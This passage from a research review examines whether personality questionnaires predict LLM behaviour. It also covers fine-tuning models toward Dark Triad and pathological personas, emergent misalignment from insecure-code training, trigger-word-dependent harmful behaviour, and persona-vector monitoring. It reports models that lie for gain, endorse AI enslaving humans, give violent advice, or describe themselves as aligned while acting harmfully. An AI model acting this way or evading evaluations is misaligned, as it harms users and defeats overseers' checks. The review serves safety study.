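| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences to detect. The models' self-descriptions barely reflected those differences, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness is the strongest example because the human raters were most consistent about it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard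 deviations above average.

Noisy ratings could be hiding a stronger relationship. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, and psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

For verbosity, the reliability of the human ratings is 0.31, and its square root is about 0.56. Even a perfect self-report could therefore not be expected to correlate with these ratings above 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, and 0.40 / 0.56 is about 0.72, close to the 0.71 that Contreras reports from unrounded figures. (Contreras labels the result as corrected for the unreliability of both measures, but the arithmetic fits a correction for the ratings alone. Correcting for the questionnaire as well would give about 0.74.)

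So verbosity may be an exception, but the correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 widens it to roughly −0.32 to 1.26, though a correlation can't exceed 1. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The corrected correlations for the other four traits remain low.

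An average of 0.09 is poor by human standards, though perhaps less so than it looks. People's self-reports agree much better with reports from friends and relatives, but friends and relatives have known them for years, while Contreras's raters saw only a few answers. Self-reports agree less well with behaviour in laboratory tasks. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review in which people's self-reports correlated with behavioural measures of the same trait at only about 0 to 0.20, a range that includes 0.09.

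The study has other limits. Its 20 requests covered a small part of what models do. The items were in a survey format, while the behaviour came from ordinary chat, and models may respond differently to surveys. Even within the questionnaire, the direct statements and the scenarios produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. None of the five traits is antagonism or close to it, so the study is evidence about self-description in general, not about harmful personas specifically.

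### Why LLM judges agreed with the models

The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher using only LLM judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire predicted the models' behavior.

Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. The judges are language models with similar training, so their ratings may reflect the same learned picture of a responsive assistant. Contreras controlled for length, heavy formatting and enthusiasm to test whether these features explained the ratings, but the link between self-report and the judges' ratings did not weaken.

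The evidence for a bias shared by models and judges is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042 in a single test, uncorrected for the study's other comparisons. The human ratings are also noisier, because people rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers while the judges rated all of them. Correcting for that noise raises 0.18 to 0.26.

Contreras also tested more formally whether self-reports, judges and people were all measuring one trait with independent errors. If they were, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, but the interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single trait with independent errors could still explain the results. A study that checks self-reports only against LLM judges can't rule out the bias, whether or not it is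 real.

### Choices in tasks and scenarios

Han and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their behavior on tasks that psychologists use on people. They gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Other tasks measured whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed, whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it linked social groups with stereotyped words.

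Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model had 82% of its links in the same direction as in people.

Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to the user changed little, and this small effect depended on the persona's wording. One could object that agreeable people are not necessarily sycophantic, so there may be little reason to expect some of these links.

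Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, addressed this objection by building the test of behaviour from the questionnaire items themselves. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded each as advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation to do this. From each statement they generated 16 dilemmas in which a user asks for advice and one of two possible actions fits the statement. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the action they preferred. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

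To compare models' self-reports with their recommendations, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model could not score well just by giving the socially accepted answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

Questionnaire scores and the share of impulsive choices are not on the same scale, because the share depends on how tempting the researchers made the dilemmas. A more serious problem is that a model's rank on the questionnaire often failed to predict its rank in the dilemmas. Impulsivity is a core facet of disinhibition, so this result bears directly on a clinical trait. But the dilemmas measured advice to users, and a model that tells somebody to book a holiday will not necessarily act rashly when it controls a server.

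### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *The Personality Illusion*, argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the earlier paper's test was too hard. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviour above about 0.20, so agreeableness shouldn't be expected to predict behaviour in a single task. The researchers therefore used the theory of planned behaviour and asked about attitudes and intentions towards a particular act in a particular setting. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. For example, they asked a model whether it intended to turn cards over carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

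Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four kinds of behaviour. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for three of the four, which is within the human range. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. On the fourth behaviour, implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had expected this from research on people and left implicit bias out of the 0.40 average. Including it lowers the average to 0.25.

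They then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how a safety team would use a questionnaire. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
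| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. The models still answered the questionnaire fairly similarly (0.59 across the two arrangements), but their behaviour changed completely, and no questionnaire can predict behaviour that unstable. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. If a model has just rated a policy of resisting pressure, that policy is still in its context when the pressure comes.

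Honesty held up much better, so some self-reports contain information about behaviour in another conversation. But the questions have to concern a specific behaviour that depends more on the model's training than on the immediate context, and the result also varies by model. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same company as Haiku, the correlation was negative even within one conversation, at −0.53. A researcher would have to check each model's answers against its behaviour before trusting them, so a questionnaire would save much less work.

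Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier in 75% of model-task combinations, but it did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. An induced persona can therefore have a distinctive and consistent questionnaire profile while the model's behaviour stays much the same.

These results contradict those of Contreras less directly than they seem to. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the settings of one model at a time and tested whether its behaviour changed along with its answers, whereas Contreras tested whether models that report more of a trait than other models also show more of it. The evidence on this second question is discouraging for a safety team that wants to pick the less manipulative of two models, because that choice depends on comparing models.

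### Do different scales measure different traits?

Discriminant validity has had less attention. In Contreras's questionnaire, guardedness was almost independent of the other four traits, and none of the five simply duplicated a Big Five trait. But responsiveness included items from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour that Contreras had started with, so many items written to measure separate tendencies instead reflected one general picture of a good assistant.

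Han and colleagues gave models a persona high in self-regulation and found that self-reported conscientiousness was an even stronger sign of the persona than self-reported self-regulation. The two traits are closely related in people too, but the persona also lowered agreeableness and openness, which was unintended.

Agreement bias can also make unrelated traits look correlated. A model that tends to agree will score higher on every scale made mostly of forward items. If a sample included several such models, scores for antagonism, detachment and psychoticism would rise together, which could look like the general factor that psychologists suspect in people.

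### What this means for the PID-5

The PID-5 is very vulnerable to agreement bias because only 16 of its 220 items are reverse-keyed. The midpoint of its scale is 1.5, so if agreement bias raised a model's answers by 0.5, a model with a middling level of a trait would score 2.0 on any facet without reversed items. The version of GPT-3.5 that scored highest on almost every domain in Hamalwa's study could have a broadly disturbed profile, but we would also expect such scores from a model that agrees with most statements. Researchers could add reversed items, or reverse the order of the answer options for half the statements. Meyer and colleagues propose the second method, but nobody has tested it yet.

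The content of the questionnaires is also a difficulty. People answer the 100-item *Personality Inventory for DSM-5 Faceted Brief Form (PID-5-FBF)* (Maples, Carter and colleagues, 2013) according to "how you would describe yourself", and many of its statements concern feelings, relationships and past experiences that a language model lacks or cannot be assumed to have. Taubenfeld and colleagues had to drop 105 of their 260 statements because they described reflexes, abilities or things that happen to a person, such as sweating when anxious, and could not be rewritten as advice.

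Removing items from the PID-5 in a similar way would probably affect detachment and negative affectivity most, because intimacy avoidance, lack of pleasure and fear of separation assume a human life. Manipulativeness, deceitfulness and irresponsibility would lose fewer items, because a model can manipulate a user, deceive them or act irresponsibly toward them. Unfortunately, respondents also have the most reason to give socially desirable answers about antagonism, the domain that includes manipulativeness and deceitfulness.

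Rewording the items for AI is probably not enough, since Tosato and colleagues' adapted items did not produce steadier answers and Contreras's did not predict behaviour. A more promising approach, based on Kocielnik and colleagues, would be to replace general statements about manipulation with questions about a specific act, such as misleading a customer to close a sale, and then test the model in that situation in a separate conversation. None of Kocielnik and colleagues' four tasks was this antagonistic, so it is not known whether the answers would predict behaviour here.

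The PID-5 also has an informant version, which suits a language model better because the informant could rate transcripts of what the model did and skip the items that do not apply. The informant would usually be an LLM judge, and Contreras's result for responsiveness is a good reason to have people rate a sample of the same transcripts.

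## Can training give a model a dark persona?

When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-ratings changed a lot but their behaviour changed little. Training might change behaviour more than an instruction does, because it changes the model's weights. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on the questionnaire answers a dark personality would give, or on the choices a depressed or paranoid person might make. They then measured behaviour the training had not covered. Harmful characters have also appeared after training on data that described no character.

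### The Dark Triad in 318 people

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first studied people to get a profile to compare the models with. They gave 318 adults the SD3, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas and several games, and 277 completed every task.

The empathy questionnaire has three scales. The first covers cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what others feel, and the second covers affective resonance, which is sympathy with those feelings. The third covers affective dissonance, meaning contrary reactions such as enjoying somebody else's pain. A high score on the third scale means the person rarely has such reactions, so a low score is worrying.

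Each of the 20 dilemmas was a choice about whether to carry out a harmful act. In the ten incongruent dilemmas, the act would prevent a greater harm, so a person who looks only at outcomes would accept it and a person who follows a rule against harming others would refuse. In the ten congruent dilemmas, the benefit would be too small to justify the harm, so both people would refuse.

In each of the deception task's six rounds, the participant knew the payoffs and sent a message to another player who did not. In three rounds, lying benefited the participant at the other player's expense. In the other three, telling the truth helped the other player at little or no cost to the participant.

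Lulla and colleagues then tried to predict each Dark Triad score from all the other measures, and checked the predictions on people they had left out of the fitting. The usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. It was 0.54 for psychopathy, 0.26 for Machiavellianism and −0.09 for narcissism. The other measures were therefore slightly worse than useless for predicting how narcissistic a new person was.

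Low affective empathy was associated with all three traits, most strongly with psychopathy. Machiavellian people were also more willing to accept harm in the incongruent dilemmas. Narcissism seemed to be associated with good cognitive empathy and with lying for gain, but these links come from the model that failed to predict new cases.

Lulla and colleagues call affective dissonance the central deficit that connects the three traits, and it was the strongest predictor of the overall score. But they also ran a network analysis to confirm an earlier finding that affective dissonance was central. In that analysis, affective resonance was more central (1.21 against 1.00), and psychopathy ranked between the two.

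### Fifty-six variants of seven models

Lulla and colleagues next fine-tuned seven models: four from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, two versions of Gemini Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B. The training data came from older questionnaires for each trait, with every item answered as an extreme scorer would. The Machiavellianism set had 36 items, the narcissism set 40, and the psychopathy set 64, although OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy items for its own models. A fourth set combined all three.

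To guard against agreement bias, the researchers reworded some items so that half the correct answers were "agree" and half "disagree". They also trained "light" variants on the opposite answers. Each model had four dark and four light variants, for a total of 56.

The table compares the dark variants with the original models. Each figure is an average over the seven models, which Lulla and colleagues tested five times each.

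| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian training | Narcissistic training | Psychopathic training | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (SD3, 1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism (SD3, 1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy (SD3, 1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Harm accepted, congruent dilemmas | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
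| Harm accepted, incongruent dilemmas | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Lies for gain, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Truths that help the other player, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.31 |

The rise in SD3 scores is the least surprising result, because some of the training data closely resembles SD3 items, although no item appears word for word. For example, the narcissism training set and the SD3 both include items about being the centre of attention and about embarrassment at compliments.

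The dilemmas are better evidence because the training data did not include any tasks that involved judging dilemmas. The combined variant still accepted harm in 44.3% of the congruent cases, about twice the original rate. Affective dissonance scores fell from 4.64 to 2.39 after Machiavellian training, 2.89 after psychopathic training and 3.17 after narcissistic training. The light variants had lower SD3 scores than the original models, so fine-tuning on questionnaires does not by itself make a model darker.

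The effect on deception was smaller. Even the narcissistic variants told only about 0.6 more lies over three rounds than the original models, which already lied for gain in about a third of the rounds. The kind of training accounted for 68% of the variation in Machiavellianism scores but only 5% of the variation in helpful truth-telling.

### How closely do the models mirror people?

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the trained models closely mirrored human antisocial profiles, and some of the results support this. In people, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more closely related to each other than to narcissism, and Machiavellian training likewise raised psychopathy scores more than narcissism scores. Narcissistic training raised cognitive empathy from 3.62 to 4.16, as the human data would suggest.

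However, the training hardly separated the three traits. Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained for. The original models also scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the increases may be a fairer comparison, but psychopathy rose most in every variant, including the narcissistic one (1.20 points, against 1.04 for narcissism). Machiavellian training raised psychopathy scores by 1.70 points, more than psychopathic training did (1.42). The missing items for OpenAI's models may explain part of that difference. Even so, the result looks more like one general shift towards antagonism than three separate personas. *Exploitation Without Deception*, a steering study of the Dark Triad, looks for separate traits inside a model.

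The empathy results also differ: psychopathy was the trait most strongly associated with low scores on the affective dissonance scale in people, but Machiavellian training lowered these scores the most in the models.

The dilemmas give a more detailed test, because psychologists designed them to separate two reasons for refusing to do harm. Let U be the probability that concern for the outcome decides the answer, and let D be the probability that a rule against harm leads to a refusal when concern for the outcome does not decide. In a congruent dilemma either reason leads to a refusal, while in an incongruent one only the rule does:

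refusals in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

refusals in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. The original models refused in 77.7% of congruent and 50.4% of incongruent dilemmas, so U is 0.27 and D is 0.504 / 0.727, or 0.69. The Machiavellian variants refused in 46.0% and 28.8%, which makes U 0.17 and D 0.35. (These are rough figures, because they use averages over all the models.)

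Machiavellian training therefore weakened both reasons. Lulla and colleagues interpret the acceptance of harm as strategic moral flexibility, but a strategist would still care whether the harm achieved anything. In people, Machiavellianism went with accepting harm in the incongruent dilemmas and was almost unrelated to accepting it in the congruent ones. In the models, acceptance rose more in the congruent dilemmas. A variant that had simply become more willing to accept harmful proposals would produce the same figures.

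The human data provide only a weak profile of narcissism for an AI model to match. Lulla and colleagues point out that the narcissistic variants told the most lies and that lying predicted narcissism in people, but the statistical model fitted to the human data that included lying had an R² below zero.

The statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. The analysis treats every run as a separate subject, although five runs of one model resemble each other more than five people do. The reported degrees of freedom imply 366 runs, but five runs each of the 56 variants and the seven original models would give only 315. The number of independent subjects is closer to seven, one for each original model, and six of those models come from two companies. A stricter analysis would probably still support the increase in Machiavellianism from 2.73 to 4.22, but probably not the difference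 between 1.62 and 1.53 lies.

The researchers also used an instruction that described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and told it to reflect the relevant traits. They did this to keep the models from copying the training answers too closely, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because the variants may have learned a character or only which character to play when told to play one.

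The tests also leave much of a persona unmeasured. The models answered with numbers or yes-or-no choices, and Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting to short answers made the variants poor at general use. We therefore don't know whether a psychopathic variant would manipulate somebody over a long conversation. The researchers also left out the gambling and balloon games, which measure risk taking, because they depend on feedback from one round to the next. As a result, the study provides a good deal of evidence about antagonism but very little about disinhibition.

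### Training on choices instead of self-descriptions

Lulla and colleagues did not include a comparison variant that was negative but not Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic. Milano and Marocco included such a control in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They also trained their models on choices between actions instead of answers to questions about oneself.

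One training set had 1,000 examples for depression, and another had 1,000 for paranoid personality disorder. A separate language model wrote the paranoia scenarios from the DSM-5 criteria. In one, a neighbour looks at the house, and the paranoid response is to close the blinds because the neighbour must be watching. Each scenario came with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. The model being trained learned to output only the number of an unhealthy response, so during training it read suspicious sentences but never practised writing them.

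These personas lie mostly outside the Dark Triad. The AMPD places both depressivity and suspiciousness under negative affectivity and detachment.

Milano and Marocco trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, then gave them the beginnings of sentences to complete. After "I feel", the healthy version of Llama gave "grateful" a probability of 0.40. In the depressed version, the most likely words included "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). The training changed how the model wrote about itself, even though every output it was trained on was a single digit.

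They also used standard questionnaires for depression and paranoia. Instead of sampling answers, they read off the probability that the model gave to each permitted answer:

score = probability of the unhealthy answers / probability of all permitted answers

This avoids random variation between runs, but it also prevents the model from refusing. A model that would nearly always decline to answer still gets a score, based on its preference among answers it would rarely give. The results for Qwen were as follows.

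| What the model learned to choose | Depression score | Paranoia score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative responses with no diagnosis behind them | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The control in the last row, which received generally negative training, scored 0.82 on depression, close to the depressed model's 0.88, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. The depressed model differs from the control in its low paranoia score. The paranoid model shows the reverse pattern, so the training induced two different profiles and not just a gloomy tone. Lulla and colleagues found much less separation among their dark traits.

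The separation is only partial, because anxiety rose in both models. Anxiety accompanies both conditions in people too, so this is realistic, but a high anxiety score would not distinguish the two personas. The training also affected sentences unrelated to psychology. Milano and Marocco measured how far each model's word probabilities had moved from those of the healthy version, using a statistic that is 0 when nothing has changed. For the depressed Llama, it was 0.88 for psychological sentences and 0.50 for neutral ones such as "The capital of France is". The gap was wider for the paranoid Qwen, at 1.44 and 0.36.

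Training and prompting had different effects. When Milano and Marocco told the original Qwen to act paranoid, it added reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. The trained model acted paranoid without being told to. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who had stopped speaking to it and friends who were spreading rumours. Because a language model has no boss, the training seems to have produced the voice of a paranoid human more than that of a suspicious AI assistant. The study did not test for an agent that suspects its users and acts on that suspicion, which would concern a developer more.

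No clinician checked the scenarios, and the model that wrote them may have relied on a stereotype of each disorder. If so, the questionnaires may have measured how well the trained model learned those stereotypes.

### A harmful persona that nobody specified

Emergent misalignment can occur without a questionnaire or a diagnosis. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws and no comments or explanations. The researchers first released the work in February 2025 and published an extended version in *Nature* in January 2026.

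The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In some of these answers the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent or illegal advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Training on secure code did not produce the behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. Secretly putting flaws into a stranger's program suggests malice in a way that supplying them for a lesson does not.

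The third comparison was with models that had learned to comply with harmful requests but did not become broadly hostile. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave malicious answers to harmless ones. A test that only counts refusals would therefore have missed the problem.

Training on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues gave a model "evil" instructions and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. Other groups produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports.

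The effect also appears in a model with no post-training, so it doesn't require a developer to have first trained the model as an assistant. The exact rate in that model is uncertain because the researchers had to embed their questions in a web program to get answers other than code. One answer, for example, was a pop-up message inviting the reader to join a cult, which counts as both insecure code and misalignment.

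A popular explanation, the persona selection model, is that a model learns which traits go together by reading about many kinds of people in pretraining. Training it to sabotage code is then evidence that the assistant is a malicious character, and the model writes as that character on other subjects too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some direct support, reporting that models rewarded for incorrect advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

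In clinical terms, the answers suggest antagonism, but they don't fit Machiavellianism well. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, whereas a Machiavellian person manipulates others to get something. Praising Nazis in answer to an ordinary question achieves nothing for the model and reveals that it is harmful.

### Is the persona consistent?

If the training selects a malicious character, one might expect the model to describe itself as malicious. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data. Each version was asked 150 times whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. An LLM judge also rated each version's answers to 350 questions on sensitive subjects.

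The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Their behaviour matched this choice. When asked each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, but still gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

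Weckauff and colleagues found the same division when they showed each version one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial version picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code version picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14%.

Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different training data produce different personas, some coherent and some "inverted". They suggest that training on code, security or law strengthens harmful behaviour without changing the model's self-description to match. But a deceitful character would also describe itself as aligned and disown its harmful answers, so the inverted pattern could be consistent with high antagonism. These tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations, although the inverted versions rated themselves slightly more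 misaligned than the original did (0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1), which fits badly with determined lying.

Under either reading, a safety team using a questionnaire would identify the version trained on bad financial advice but might well clear the one trained on bad legal advice, although the two are about equally harmful. Even the accurate self-reports may not come from self-knowledge, because a model writing as a villain would describe itself as a villain. Testing behaviour is safer, but it takes repeated attempts, because every version looked more harmful over ten runs than over one.

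### Or does the model lose the ability to keep characters apart?

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages the model's general ability to play characters. They call this persona-model collapse. A model could become worse at distinguishing a monk from a mercenary whether or not its own assistant persona had turned dark.

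The study tested four models from the GPT and Qwen families, each in three versions: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Each version answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 people, such as a tour guide specialised in Himalayan plants. It answered every question ten times in each role.

After the insecure-code training, the answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its original answers and in 73% after the harmful training. The models also became less consistent within a role. Costa and Vicente measure this as

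robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

Robustness fell by 75% on average, which means roughly four times as much variation. After training, GPT-4o's ten answers to the same question in the same role differed by at least four points on the six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases, up from none before training.

The secure-code models weaken this evidence. Their robustness fell by 60%, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general, not from harmful content. GPT-4o's share of extreme answers also rose to 48% after secure-code training. But harmful training more often changed an answer by two points or more, while harmless training mostly moved it by one.

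Costa and Vicente checked several other explanations. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple task with the same answer format. On a Big Five questionnaire, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were extreme rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after harmful training and fell slightly, to 27.1%, after harmless training. This result is clearer than the one for moral values. But the coherence of Qwen3's answers to open questions fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after insecure-code training and to 45.6 after secure-code training, so some of these models had deteriorated in ways unrelated to harm.

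Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3, at the activations that 1,000 different roles produced. They estimated how many directions the roles differed along with the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Ten equally important directions give 10, and a single direction gives 1. A shift of all the roles towards a darker character would leave this number unchanged. In the final layer it was 10.5% lower after harmful training, about 7 percentage points more than the fall after harmless training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, so the collapse inside the model is modest.

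When Costa and Vicente had the original models play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly all the moral values highly, including those two. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence against the idea that the training merely selects a toxic character. Agreement bias is a simpler explanation for the high ratings, because agreeing with a statement on this questionnaire raises the score. Under either explanation, a model that recommends crimes could score high on moral concern.

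Persona selection and collapse can both be true, but they need different tests. A trait score might detect a stable dark character. If a model's answers jump between extremes, its average score could fall in the middle of the scale, so the variation between repeated answers would be more informative than the average.

### Dark traits that depend on a cue

Some researchers have measured Dark Triad traits in models after training that was not meant to induce them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether text about AI in a model's early training data affects its later character. Post-training removed most of the effect on the three dark traits. Psychopathy scores remained higher in some models trained on text about misaligned AI, but the researchers consider that result inconclusive. Telling the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless lowered all three scores.

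O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine a model's harmful behaviour to contexts marked by a made-up word. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly only when the word was present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the word in its instructions, and tested it without the word.

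The method partly worked. The finished model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the training data and 17% of other questions, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the special midtraining. But a simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked as well or better. The results also did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

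O'Brien and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test based on the Big Five and the SD3. The model scored low on all three dark traits without the made-up word and near the top of the scale with it. With the word, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, while neuroticism and extraversion rose.

The Big Five results give a rough idea of the clinical domains that the Dark Triad leaves out. They suggest more antagonism, disinhibition and negative affectivity but less detachment, so the model had not moved towards every undesirable trait. But these results are test answers about normal traits. The model was also trained on many documents that linked the word with manipulative and reckless AI, so the high scores may mainly reflect that learned association.

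The low scores without the made-up word matter more for detection because the model still gave harmful advice in about a fifth of those cases, and far more often in the right context. A wider range of contexts had this effect than the researchers intended. Describing the assistant as being in "simulation mode", without using the made-up word, raised the rate of misaligned answers to questions like those in the training data from 21% to 43%. O'Brien and colleagues did not repeat the personality test with these everyday cues, so it is not known whether the dark traits would have appeared with them too.

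## Are the harmful traits separate inside a model?

Lulla and colleagues trained models on one Dark Triad trait at a time, but each model's scores rose on all three. The training may have strengthened a single "bad character", or it may have changed several separate traits at once. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities from questionnaire scores, so they have also looked at models' activations, where separate traits might appear as separate directions. A single detector could catch deceit, cruelty and recklessness if they all come from one bad character, but if the traits are separate, a detector built for cruelty could miss a model that lies without being cruel.

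### How a persona vector works

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in a paper of that name. Zeng and colleagues, who use the same method, define the vector for a trait as

persona vector = (mean activation over responses that express the trait) − (mean activation over responses that do not)

To get the two sets of responses, researchers instruct a model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and ask it the same questions both times. An LLM judge discards answers that don't fit the instruction or don't make sense. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) uses Chen's method of 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per persona.

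Suppose, for example, that activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. Two evil answers have activations of (5, 4) and (3, 6), so their mean is (4, 5). Two harmless answers have activations of (2, 1) and (0, 1), so their mean is (1, 1). The persona vector is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4).

For steering, adding half of this vector to the harmless average gives (2.5, 3), which is halfway to the evil average. To monitor a model, researchers measure how far its activations lie along the vector, which is called the projection:

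projection = (3 × first number + 4 × second number) / 5

where 5 is the length of the vector. The harmless average scores 1.4 and the evil average 6.4, so a new answer that scores 3.4 is two-fifths of the way from harmless to evil.

Suppose the first number measures hostility and the second measures deceit. A rude but honest answer at (5, 1) has a projection of 3.8, and so does a polite lie at (1, 4). The vector contains everything that differed between the two sets of answers, so the projection can't be used to distinguish the rude answer from the lie. The PID-5's antagonism score has the same weakness.

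The usual "evil" vector combines several traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines evil to include malice, manipulation, deception, cruelty and pleasure in human pain, which the AMPD would divide among several facets of antagonism. A vector built from such a definition can show that a model has become more evil, but not which of these traits has increased.

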